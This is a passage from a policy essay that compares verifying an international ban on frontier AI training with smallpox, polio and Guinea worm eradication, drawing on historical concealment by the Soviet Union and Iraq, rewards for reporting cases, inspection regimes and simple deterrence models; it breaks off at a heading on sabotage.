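Budgets tend to shrink in quiet years, and skills are lost with them. Smallpox vaccinators used a two-pronged needle that took some practice. Geddes reports that decades later, when health agencies wanted to vaccinate people against mpox, few staff still knew how to use it. Anne Rimoin, the mpox researcher, argues that continued surveillance keeps at least a minimal staff who can recognise a disease, test for it and respond.

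One way to fund a long search is to combine it with other work. Polio teams increasingly share campaigns with measles vaccinators, partly to save money. AI inspectors could work with officials who already visit businesses to check fire safety, working conditions or electricity meters. An OSHA inspector, for example, could look for unexplained server racks in a few extra minutes. These visits would not be a random sample, since OSHA concentrates on dangerous industries, and a general inspector might not recognise disguised chips. But in years when nobody found hidden chips, the visits would continue and their cost would be easier to defend.

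## Deliberate concealment and the incentive to report

Inspectors looking for hidden AI chips would face people trying to conceal them. Although a virus cannot plan to hide, families, health workers and governments concealed infections so often that eradication campaigns had to find ways to get people to report them.

### Hidden patients and suppressed reports

In spring 1975, when India was almost free of smallpox, health workers were containing an outbreak in Painathi, in the state of Bihar. One mother had left with her baby two days before they arrived, and her family never mentioned that the baby existed. When the two came back, the father hid them. Searchers called at every house daily, and he lied to two doctors who asked whether his wife had returned. One of the doctors then heard a rumour and went to the door to ask for a glass of water. The custom of the family's religious group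 forbade giving anything away from a house with smallpox, so when the family refused, he knew there was a case inside. The baby was four months old and had fallen ill on 30 April.

According to *India and the Himalayan Area*, some families hid patients because they objected to vaccination on religious grounds, and others because they feared that health workers would take the patient to hospital. The University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic* adds that the stigma of the disease kept many cases out of the records. Some nomads in Somalia concealed infected relatives so that other groups would not shun them.

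Officials also hid cases. D. A. Henderson recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that Indian reports passed through a hierarchy of offices that delayed and sometimes changed them. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the campaign's official history, reports that WHO wrongly listed Iran (1970 to 1972), Iraq (1971 and 1972) and Somalia (1976) as having no continuous transmission because their governments suppressed reports.

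The Somali case was especially damaging because it came when WHO was preparing to announce that the world was free of smallpox. Somalia reported an outbreak in its capital in September 1976 but did not let WHO's epidemiologists visit the affected places or travel widely. By January 1977 the outbreak seemed to be over. In March the government agreed to a nationwide search, which soon found smallpox throughout the south, as *Somalia and Djibouti* describes. More than 3,000 people caught the disease before the last case that October.

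### False records and a false vaccination drive

A different problem in polio campaigns is that people record vaccinations that never took place. In Pakistan, vaccinators mark each vaccinated child's finger with ink so that supervisors can check their work. Some parents who did not want the vaccine persuaded vaccinators to mark their children's fingers without giving it. This is worse than an open refusal, because a supervisor who sees the ink has no reason to send anyone back to the house.

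The US government gave parents another reason to distrust vaccinators. In early 2011 the CIA was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the town, hoping to obtain DNA from the compound's residents. The drive apparently failed to get any, and newspapers exposed it that July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden.

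Militants had long claimed that vaccinators were spies, and the CIA's use of a vaccination drive as cover gave them a real example. In June 2012 a Taliban commander banned polio vaccination in North Waziristan until American drone strikes stopped, and in December gunmen killed several polio workers within a few days. Militants had attacked health workers before the drive, so it was not the only cause of the violence. In 2014 the White House promised that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover, but by then polio teams had been working under suspicion for three years.

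Arms inspectors have faced the same suspicion, for similarly good reason. In 1999 journalists revealed that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Host governments would remember both cases if AI inspectors asked to enter their data centres.

### Paying people to report

The smallpox campaign's best remedy for concealment was paying people to report cases. After officials hid the large outbreak in Gulbarga, five southern Indian states began to pay 10 to 25 rupees for news of a case. By early 1974 some other states were offering 50, but this had little effect because the health workers who were supposed to publicise the reward kept quiet about it, hoping to claim it themselves. That autumn the programme offered 50 rupees to the first person to report an outbreak and another 50 to the health worker who received the report,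 so that both would gain.

The public reward went up to 100 rupees in January 1975 and to 1,000 that July, after the last known patient in India. The larger reward was about $125, or four months' pay for a labourer. People reported thousands of patients with rashes and fever. Health workers investigated every one and found no smallpox. Organisers had worried that someone might smuggle in a patient from Bangladesh to claim the money, and one person did, but officials detected it.

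In the Indian states where smallpox no longer spread continuously, the public reported 15 per cent of outbreaks in the first half of 1974, 29 per cent in the second half and 36 per cent in early 1975. Searches were also improving, so rewards may explain only part of the rise.

The reward was also useful because the programme could check how many people had heard of it. If nearly everyone knew that a report would earn several months' pay, someone would probably reveal a hidden patient. In April 1975 interviewers asked 574,517 people across India about the reward, and 61 per cent knew that it existed and how much it was.

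Surveillance is more sensitive when more people know about the reward. Suppose, for example, that five people outside the family notice a patient, and that half of those who know about the reward would report the case. If 61 per cent know, the chance of at least one report is 84 per cent. If 21 per cent know, the chance is 43 per cent. These figures assume that the five decide independently, but neighbours who share a fear of the authorities may not.

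Guinea worm programmes use the same method. The figures below come from *Progress Toward Global Eradication of Dracunculiasis* and *Progress Toward Global Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease) Eradication, January 2023–June 2024*.

| Country | Reward for reporting a human case | Share of people who knew of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 2017–18 | $360, up from $100 in 2014 | 83% in closely watched areas, 22% in Oromia |
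| Mali, 2023 | $340, up from $100 in 2018 | 84% in closely watched areas |
| South Sudan, 2023–24 | $750, up from $375 | 66% where the worm was present, 21% in other areas at risk |

Awareness of the rewards for reporting is highest where health workers are already looking for cases, and much lower where they would most need the public's help. It can also fall. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* reports that in Chad, 62 per cent of people surveyed in areas under surveillance knew of the rewards in 2024, but only 55 per cent did in the first half of 2025.

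### The Soviet smallpox weapon

Rewards can persuade neighbours and local officials to report. They are much less useful against a state determined to keep a secret, as the Soviet Union was, even though it did the most to start the smallpox campaign.

The Soviet Union pressed for eradication for years before WHO agreed to a serious effort. It pledged 25 million doses of vaccine a year, according to Carroll's *At the height of the Cold War, the US and Soviet Union*, and provided more than 75 million in 1967 alone. Viktor Zhdanov, the deputy health minister who had proposed the campaign in 1958, later joined other scientists in urging the Soviet leadership to apply new genetic methods to biological weapons.

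The Soviet weapons programme began long before the eradication campaign. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates it to a secret decree of 1928. After the Second World War the army built an institute near Zagorsk, outside Moscow, to turn viruses into weapons. Zilinskas thinks smallpox may have been the most powerful weapon of that period.

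In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. At about the same time it began a second, larger programme that used genetic engineering, and it ran much of this programme through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By the late 1980s the programme had dozens of sites, and some estimates put its workforce at around 60,000. *Biohazard*, Alibek's memoir of helping to run Biopreparat, describes stockpiles of dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Other specialists dispute some of his claims, particularly about intercontinental missiles designed to carry germs, but not that the smallpox weapon existed.

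The programme may also have caused a smallpox outbreak while the Soviet Union was helping to eradicate the disease. The army tested weapons in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea. According to Zilinskas, virus from a test drifted to a research ship and infected a scientist, who passed it to 11 others in the port of Aralsk, five of whom died. He dates the outbreak to 1972, but most accounts date it to 1971 and report ten cases and three deaths. Atlas and Clover, in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare*, find the link to the weapons programme troubling but want the source investigated further. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to WHO, and outsiders learned of it about thirty years later.

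Secrecy on this scale depended on telling most employees a false story. Vector, the Siberian virus institute, employed about 4,200 people, but only around 30 were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons. Others believed, or said they believed, that they were developing vaccines or defences. One senior scientist later scoffed that even a novice could have worked out the purpose.

Western governments had suspicions but little proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to inspect the plant. An early British draft had included a way to investigate violations, but the United States and the Soviet Union left most of it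 out of the final text.

The full extent of the programme emerged only after two senior insiders defected (Chas, 2022). Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in October 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. Together they told Western intelligence that the Soviet Union had mass-produced smallpox as a weapon.

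Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990, and Mikhail Gorbachev denied everything. Foreign experts began visiting Biopreparat's laboratories in 1991, but their hosts still lied about what the visitors were seeing. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had broken the convention and ordered it to stop. But the visits gradually stopped, Russia never opened its military laboratories, and Zilinskas reports that under Vladimir Putin officials again say the work was purely defensive.

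The programme therefore lasted 64 years, and for twenty of them it violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed. WHO's certificate of smallpox eradication remained true throughout, because it covered infections in people, not virus in military storage. An AI certificate could likewise be true and incomplete if it covered civilian data centres but not military ones.

### Iraq, from 1991 to 2003

Western intelligence underestimated the Soviet programme. In Iraq it first underestimated hidden weapons work, then saw it where there was none.

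After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and gave inspectors far greater powers. Within months, the inspectors uncovered the secret uranium-enrichment work that earlier inspections had missed.

The biological programme took longer to uncover. Iraq denied for four years that it had made germ weapons. Inspectors then compared the country's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, with the amount its hospitals could have used, and found that several tons were unaccounted for. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to producing anthrax and botulinum toxin. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a huge collection of documents it had been hiding.

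Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. This was largely true, but after so many lies few people believed it. Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons secretly in 1991, without inspectors or adequate records, so it could not prove what it had done.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and put the chance that smallpox was part of its biological programme at even. Inspectors returned in November, made hundreds of visits and found no sign that banned work had resumed. They asked for more time, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. More than a thousand people then searched the country for over a year. They found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and its biological one by 1996.

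If a government was initially 90 per cent sure that Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought inspectors had an even chance of finding them each year, it would still have been 82 per cent sure after a year without a discovery. The inspectors had less than four months. Some officials went further and treated the lack of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding things, so no inspection could have cleared it.

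An Iraqi defector in Germany, an engineer code-named Curveball, also misled them by describing mobile germ-weapons laboratories. American officials repeated his account in public, and he later admitted making it up. He claimed to have inside knowledge, as Pasechnik had, so a rule of always or never believing defectors would have been wrong about one of them. Physical evidence was a better guide. Missing growth medium supported the suspicion about germ weapons in 1995, while nobody ever found Curveball's laboratories.

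An AI agreement would have to guard against both errors. If monitors dismiss weak evidence, they may miss a programme as large as Biopreparat, but if they treat every gap in the records as proof of guilt, they may start a war over chips that no longer exist. To avoid repeating Iraq's mistake, a country that wants to scrap old AI chips should do it in front of inspectors. If it crushes 10,000 of them privately, it may never be able to prove that it isn't hiding them.

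### How many people would have to keep quiet?

Some of the people working on a covert AI project have to know what it is doing. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and its paper had 31 authors. The paper on DeepSeek-R1, which used about ten times as much computation, lists around 200. These figures include people who did supporting research but leave out technicians and managers. A covert team could also copy published methods and have AI write much of its code, so a few dozen people might be enough for a training run just above the limit in MIRI's draft.

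If N people know about a concealed project for T years, and each independently has a probability e of reporting it in any given year, the probability of at least one report is 1 − (1 − e)^(NT). The table applies this formula to a two-year project.

| People who know | e = 1 in 100 | e = 1 in 1,000 | e = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% | 4% |
| 2,000 | almost 100% | 98% | 33% |

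The Soviet case gives a very rough idea of how low e can be in a police state. Suppose 1,000 people knew enough to expose the second programme, which is only a guess. Pasechnik defected 17 years after it began, which gives a rate of one such defection per 17,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 people would have about a 2 per cent chance of exposure in two years. The rate should be much higher in an open society, where an engineer can call a journalist or change jobs. But the formula treats people as independent, and a project would choose loyal staff and watch them.

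Evaders can also spread a project over many small sites, which makes each site harder to find but involves more people who might report it. MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee the silence of every technician in a secret frontier-scale run spread over tens of thousands of sites. That argument is strong for the largest runs but much weaker for a project that fits in one building, where the owner might do the repairs.

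### Protection and rewards for AI whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among the simplest ways to check compliance, since they have many precedents and need no new technology. But they say it is unclear how well these programmes work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Interviews with staff have a similar weakness, since some people lie well.

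Existing law offers AI whistleblowers some protection but little money. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, so it would not cover a secret project at 10^24 FLOP. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would cover many more workers but would not pay them a reward either. The European Union's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

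These laws protect people from losing their jobs, but someone who exposed a government's secret project might face prison or worse, and would need to leave the country with their family. MIRI's plan includes "safe harbor" and incentives for researchers who report illegal work. For people like Pasechnik, safe harbor has to mean asylum, and potential witnesses would need to know in advance which embassies will take them in.

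Financial regulators have shown that large rewards are workable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in a successful case worth over $1 million, and in 2023 it paid one person nearly $279 million. An AI inspectorate could pay $10 million for a confirmed report of a hidden site and still spend far less than it would on finding the site through random visits. A leading AI researcher would want much more than the four months' wages that persuaded Indian labourers, because they might never work in the field again.

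High rewards attract false reports. In 2025, Guinea worm programmes investigated more than a thousand reports for every infection they found. Someone might also plant chips in a rival's warehouse to claim the reward, much as one person brought a smallpox patient into India to claim one. Inspectors would have to check where the chips came from before paying.

The inspectorate could also copy India's survey by asking electricians, data-centre technicians, customs officers and chip dealers whether they knew about the reward, roughly how much it was and how to claim it safely. If 80 per cent knew about it in one country and 20 per cent in another, a year without reports would be weaker evidence that the second country had no unsanctioned project. A government that refused to allow the survey would give inspectors a reason to look more closely.

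### Challenge inspections and key researchers

A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China could make random visits and inspect any suspected site at short notice (a "challenge inspection").

The precedent for challenge inspections is discouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but in its first 25 years no government requested one, even when publicly accusing another of cheating. A request is a formal accusation, and it can embarrass the accuser if inspectors find nothing. Random visits avoid this problem because they require no accusation.

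Inspections also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Daley points out that records of how a country uses its chips could reveal how fast it can mobilise computing power, or which sites do military work. A rival could store the records and learn more from them later with better AI. He would therefore have inspectors show exactly what they collected and kept, so that the host could check that they had taken only what they needed to judge compliance. A promise to ignore everything else would not be very convincing after the CIA's vaccination drive and the eavesdropping in Iraq.

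Governments could also watch people instead of buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and believe that a much smaller group, probably hundreds, is critical to progress. One MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 stopped, algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its present rate. Governments could interview these people, as Barnett suggests, and could also place auditors in companies that used to do frontier research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps at least two resident inspectors at nearly every nuclear power plant.

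Monitoring of researchers would catch some work that chip controls miss. By one early estimate, developers tested about two-thirds of recent improvements in AI algorithms on less computing power than 16 H100s, which anyone could legally own under MIRI's draft. Silence among researchers has also given away a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

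However, the list of people to watch could grow quickly. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of the field. A talented student may not be on any list. Regular interviews would also intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, and a government running its own secret project could coach its scientists before their interviews.

### When cheating pays

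Inspections, rewards and interviews can also deter projects from starting. Suppose that a successful secret project is worth G to a government or company, that discovery in time would stop it and bring a penalty L, and that the chance of this is p. The expected benefit of trying is

(1 − p)G − pL

which is positive only if p is below G/(G + L). If the prize is as large as the penalty, a detection probability above 50 per cent is enough to deter a rational evader. If the prize is worth nine times the penalty, it takes more than 90 per cent, and if it is worth 99 times the penalty, more than 99 per cent.

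The required probability of detection falls if the project might fail anyway. If an undetected project succeeds with probability s, sG replaces G in the formula. A prize nine times the penalty, with a one-in-ten chance of success, would require a detection probability of just over 47 per cent. However, evaders may overestimate their chances, and they respond to the detection rate they expect, which may differ from the true one.

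The penalty also has to be believable. If an evader expects only one discovered violation in ten to be punished, L shrinks to a tenth of its nominal value. If the prize equals the full penalty, the detection probability needed to deter evasion then rises from 50 to 91 per cent. The Soviet leadership had reason to expect leniency. When Pasechnik exposed the programme, Britain and the United States protested only in private because they wanted to avoid a public quarrel and avoid weakening Gorbachev, and work continued for nearly two more years.

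### Would frightened governments enforce a ban?

MIRI answers that an AI ban would come with much stronger enforcement. Governments would sign it only if their leaders believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, and leaders who believed that would go to great lengths to stop anyone from building it. They would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed, they would sabotage or destroy the offender's AI infrastructure, even at the risk of retaliation. They would also spend billions on better monitoring and accept more intrusive inspections of their own sites, so both the penalty and the chance of detection would rise.

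The same belief would make a secret project less attractive. If a leader gave the project a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and thought that catastrophe would be more than 19 times as bad as success would be good, they would expect a net loss even without inspectors. The people most likely to cheat are therefore those who do not share the fear behind the treaty, or who think they can build the system safely when others can't.

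A ban could make cheating more attractive, because once everyone else has stopped, even a small secret project might take the lead. Criminal organisations as well as governments might see an opportunity. Daley observes that if a large lead in AI brings lasting dominance, the leading country has little incentive to take part in monitoring.

Fear of a rival's secret project makes a government's own project worth even more to it. Suppose that a government values its own success at three times the penalty, so that a 75 per cent chance of detection would deter it. It then decides that a rival is as likely as not to be cheating, and that the rival's success would do it harm equal to 12 times the penalty unless it had a project of its own. The project is now worth nine times the penalty (three plus half of 12), and deterring the government takes a 90 per cent chance of detection. Soviet scientists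 heard a similar argument from their superiors, who told them that the Americans were still making biological weapons, although the United States had renounced them in 1969. Inspections that could reassure each side about the other would therefore reduce the temptation to cheat as well as the chance of getting away with it.

Very severe threats also have drawbacks. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, so an evader there might not believe the threat. Governments would also want to be almost certain before carrying it out, which gives an evader time. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they would have trouble persuading others that their intelligence was right. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Governments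 are more likely to impose these smaller penalties, although in theory they deter less.

Harsh punishment also gives people who have already broken the rules a reason to stay hidden. India's smallpox programme faced this problem when beggars refused to isolate because their families would have had nothing to eat. Stephen Jones, an American epidemiologist, spent 1,800 rupees of programme money on a house, rice and other supplies for one such family, although his superiors had rejected the idea. The programme later adopted the practice and supported hundreds of families until the patients recovered. An AI inspectorate could similarly buy undeclared chips at a fair price during an amnesty, and grant immunity to the first member of a secret project who reports it.

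## Eradication or control: which aim suits frontier AI

Good inspections and a generous amnesty might still leave some covert AI projects running. Health agencies face the same problem with most diseases, so before they try to eradicate one they ask whether reaching zero cases is realistic, and they usually decide it is not. From 1989 to 1992, an expert task force convened by the Carter Center screened 94 infectious diseases. CDC's *Recommendations of the International Task Force for Disease Eradication* lists only six that the group thought were probably eradicable with the technology of the time. More than 30 years later, none of the six has been eradicated, though campaigns against polio and Guinea worm have come close.

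### What makes a disease eradicable

Dowdle gives three main tests for whether a disease can be eradicated. Health workers must have a practical way to recognise infections that can spread, they must have an intervention that stops the spread, and the infection must depend on people, with no animal host to sustain it. Someone should also have shown that the strategy works in one region, and governments must be willing to support it to the end. According to *Evaluation of the International Task Force for Disease Eradication*, the task force also asked whether eradication was necessary or control would be enough.

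Smallpox passed every test. One dose of vaccine gave long-term protection, and Henderson recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that vaccination teams could work without refrigerators. Polio is harder to eradicate because most infections cause no symptoms, the vaccine spoils in heat and only a laboratory can confirm a case. The task force still thought polio eradication was technically feasible, and the Americas had their last case in 1991.

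| Criterion | Smallpox | Polio | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable cases | A rash on every patient | Paralysis in about 1 infection in 200 | Good match for the largest sites, poor for small ones |
| No other host | None | No animals, but a few people excrete the virus for years | Poor match: stored chips, gaming cards, copied models |
| Effective intervention | One dose of a heat-stable vaccine | Several doses of a fragile vaccine | Good match at known sites, absent at hidden ones |
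| Proof of feasibility | Western and central Africa by 1970 | The Americas by 1991 | Absent |
| Political support | Narrow at first, then broad | Broad, but weakening | Absent so far |

The largest training sites are about as easy to spot as a smallpox rash. A run on 260 chips is harder to detect, like a polio infection without symptoms, and chips in storage are harder still to find. The campaign against yaws, a disfiguring skin disease, failed partly because treatment teams missed people with dormant infections, many of whom became infectious again soon after the teams had left. An inspectorate that looked only for chips in use could similarly miss stored chips that are put to use after the inspectors leave.

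Campaigns can sometimes clear a disease from its reservoir, even in wild animals. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) describes how Western Europe got rid of rabies in foxes with an oral vaccine. An amnesty might similarly bring in stored chips, but no comparable measure can remove copies of a model or methods that researchers have already published.

Inspectors can cut off the power at a site they know about, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a reliable last resort. A vaccine protects even people whom nobody is monitoring, but nothing comparable can keep a company or state from wanting to train a model. Less drastic controls than cutting the power are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips that count their operations, are the least mature.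 Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and it would take about four more years for enough chips to have them.

Nobody has tested an AI ban in a single region. The smallpox campaign began its demonstration in western and central Africa, where some countries had the world's highest rates of the disease and its weakest health services, and the speed of its success surprised even the organisers. They had insisted on covering the whole region because nomads would otherwise have carried the virus back across borders. Two countries could pilot an AI agreement to see whether inspectors found sites planted as a test. But developers could move their work elsewhere, so success in two countries would be weak evidence about the rest of the world.

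Malaria is the closest medical precedent for an opponent that adapts. Some mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides, some parasites became resistant to drugs, and costs rose. In 1969 WHO officially changed its aim from eradication to control. People hiding AI projects could adapt faster than mosquitoes.

### Why health workers could miss some patients

The smallpox campaign succeeded without finding every patient. Epidemiologists measure spread by R, the average number of people each case infects. If R stays below one, each generation of cases is on average smaller than the last, and the outbreak eventually dies out. In a population without immunity, R equals R0. Vaccinating a share v of the population lowers R to R0(1 − v), which is below one when v is greater than 1 − 1/R0. If each patient would otherwise infect five people, protecting just over 80 per cent of the population is enough.

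Finding and isolating patients lowers R further. Suppose that vaccination has reduced R to 2, and that health workers isolate 75 per cent of patients before they infect anyone. R is then 2 × 0.25, or 0.5. A hundred cases lead to about 50 in the next generation, and the expected number of cases falls below one after seven generations, or about four months for smallpox. If R is 0.75, the same decline takes 17 generations. Real outbreaks are less regular. Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004), in *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, simulated a campaign that vaccinated only the direct contacts of patients. The campaign could contain an outbreak if doctors diagnosed cases quickly, but the size and length of the contained outbreaks varied widely.

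A small number of cases does not mean a disease is dying out. *Prospects of HIV elimination among men who have sex with men* points out that with R above one, infections can fall to a lower level and stay there.

Monitors have to look for the last few hidden AI projects, whereas a health service can sometimes leave the last few infections in an outbreak to die out. Finding 15 out of 20 projects does not weaken the other five. Each continues until it succeeds, its owner gives up or monitors find it, and someone may start a new project even if no others exist.

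On the other hand, a missed AI project does not usually lead to others. It does so only if someone leaks its model or methods, or if rivals learn of it and copy it. In the smallpox example, a patient whom health workers miss infects two others, and onward spread brings the average total to four further infections. Smallpox killed about three in ten unvaccinated patients, so the expected toll is one or two deaths. Many missed AI projects would fail, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, one success could kill everyone. The number of missed projects is therefore a poor guide to the harm they might do.

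### Almost nobody wants smallpox

Both Cold War superpowers had selfish reasons to eradicate smallpox. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* reports that travellers from India and Pakistan were bringing hundreds of cases a year into the Soviet Union, while the United States was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on controlling a disease it no longer had. Although the Soviet army wanted the virus as a weapon, the government still wanted to prevent epidemics at home. Despite these shared interests, the World Health Assembly approved the plan for the main campaign in 1966 by only two votes, because the malaria programme's troubles had made many governments doubt that eradication was possible.

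A country that got rid of smallpox was better off whatever its neighbours did, but one that gives up powerful AI loses the benefits and may fall behind a rival that cheats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang observe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that supporters of a pause regard as danger signs. Governments have not managed to get rid of tax havens, even though a country probably gains much less from becoming one than it could from advanced AI.

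Rivals may agree more easily on narrower aims. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts explore whether their governments could work together against the misuse of AI by non-state groups. A worldwide ban would need broader and much longer-lasting support. In *The challenging concept of eradication*, Caplan and Mamo (2024) use polio to show how a simple goal can lead to a campaign so long and complex that funders and governments may lose commitment.

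### The chance that at least one project succeeds

Suppose 20 governments or companies could run a covert project during some period of a ban. Each has a 10 per cent chance of trying, and monitors catch 95 per cent of attempts in time. The chance that a given actor tries and escapes detection is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent. If the actors are independent and every attempt that escapes succeeds, the chance of at least one undetected success is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5 per cent. Catching 99 per cent of attempts lowers that chance to 2.0 per cent.

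For N actors who each try with probability a, and monitors who catch an attempt in time with probability p, the general formula is

1 − [1 − a(1 − p)]^N

| Actors | Chance that each one tries | p = 80% | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2% | 7.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% | 40% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% | 39% | 9.5% |

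When the risk is small, it is roughly N × a × (1 − p), so deterring four out of five would-be evaders helps as much as cutting the share of missed attempts from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If cheaper training raises the number of capable actors from 20 to 100, monitors have to catch 99 per cent of attempts instead of 95 per cent to keep the risk at 9.5 per cent.

The result also depends on the period. If the 9.5 per cent applies to one decade, the risk over three similar decades is 26 per cent. If each undetected project had only a one-in-ten chance of success, the risk for one decade would fall to about 1 per cent.

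Independence is a doubtful assumption, but dropping it does not always make the outlook worse. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that some disguise defeats the monitors everywhere, and that otherwise they catch every attempt. They still catch 95 per cent of attempts on average, but the chance of at least one undetected success falls to 4.4 per cent, because the failures all happen together. If the disguise works, about two projects succeed undetected on average.

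The danger is greater if the actors best able to hide are also the most likely to try. Suppose monitors would catch 18 of the actors 99 per cent of the time and the other two, both powerful states, only 60 per cent of the time. The average detection rate is still about 95 per cent, and if every actor has a 10 per cent chance of trying, the total risk is still 9.5 per cent. But the two states may know they are good at hiding, which could make them more likely to try. If each has a 50 per cent chance of trying, the total risk rises to 37 per cent. Tests on typical sites would not reveal this problem.

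Nobody has measured a or p for AI, and both would change during a ban. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models a similar problem, in which AI rapidly improves the technology available to secret nuclear programmes while detection improves in steps. It concludes that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control that technology.

### A near-total ban or an enforceable limit

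MIRI wants a nearly total ban because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. Scher and colleagues also think a halt by only a few countries would gain little time. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well, developers elsewhere might take a couple of years. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it.

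Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification "toothless", since each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on with its own. MIRI's draft treaty includes extensive verification, so this criticism applies mainly to projects too small for monitors to find. A ban on those projects could still be useful. Anyone with 260 unregistered chips in one place would be breaking the rules whatever the chips were doing, so inspectors who found them would not have to prove that the chips had trained a model. But if governments suspected that many others were cheating on that scale, they might lose confidence in the limits they could enforce.

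Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supports a higher limit, though they do not recommend a particular one. They estimate each measure's "enforcement breaking point", the project size below which it stops working. They expect shutting down known sites and tracking new chips to remain feasible under quite low limits. The search for hidden sites fails first, below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. On this reasoning, governments should concentrate on eliminating runs of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP and accept weaker control over smaller ones. Health agencies make a similar compromise when they aim to eliminate a disease "as a public health problem", which WHO defined for leprosy as less than one case per 10,000 people.

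The drawback of an enforceable limit is that a run too small to detect may still be dangerous. As computation needs fell, governments would have to keep lowering the limit towards sizes they could not enforce. Because projects may be concealed, it is uncertain what limit governments could enforce even at the start. An enforceable limit is therefore a good choice only if dangerous systems need far more computation than a hidden site could supply, or if the ban also slows research.

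### Enough time to react

Another proposal sets the limit by time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, an interval known as breakout time. A version for AI, published in September 2026, would allow models and chip stocks only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from them would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. Such estimates are very uncertain, so the extra time is meant to ensure that the true interval is at least one year, long enough for governments to respond.

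The advantage is that monitors do not have to find a project immediately. If they have an independent 50 per cent chance of finding it each year, they have an 87.5 per cent chance of finding it within three years. If the yearly chance is 80 per cent, the chance of finding it within two years is 96 per cent. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by reducing the number of chips anyone may hold or by withdrawing the most capable models. If someone leaked a better training method, they could tighten both limits to compensate.

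Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, and having half the necessary material does not help a country enrich the rest. A half-finished AI system may help its developers finish it, so the second half of the work could go much faster than the first. The proposal called for developers to delete some existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-6, because its author thought AI might be able to improve itself without human help within one or two years. But nobody can yet verify deletion, and the author also put the best openly available models only six to eight months behind the leading ones. No agreement can recall the open models, so breakout time may already be shorter than the proposal requires.

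An article in War on the Rocks considers a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China would let each other monitor enough to have warning of major advances but would not agree to limit them. This would reduce the risk of surprise, but each side would have to decide for itself how to respond to a warning.

### Deterrence by sabotage

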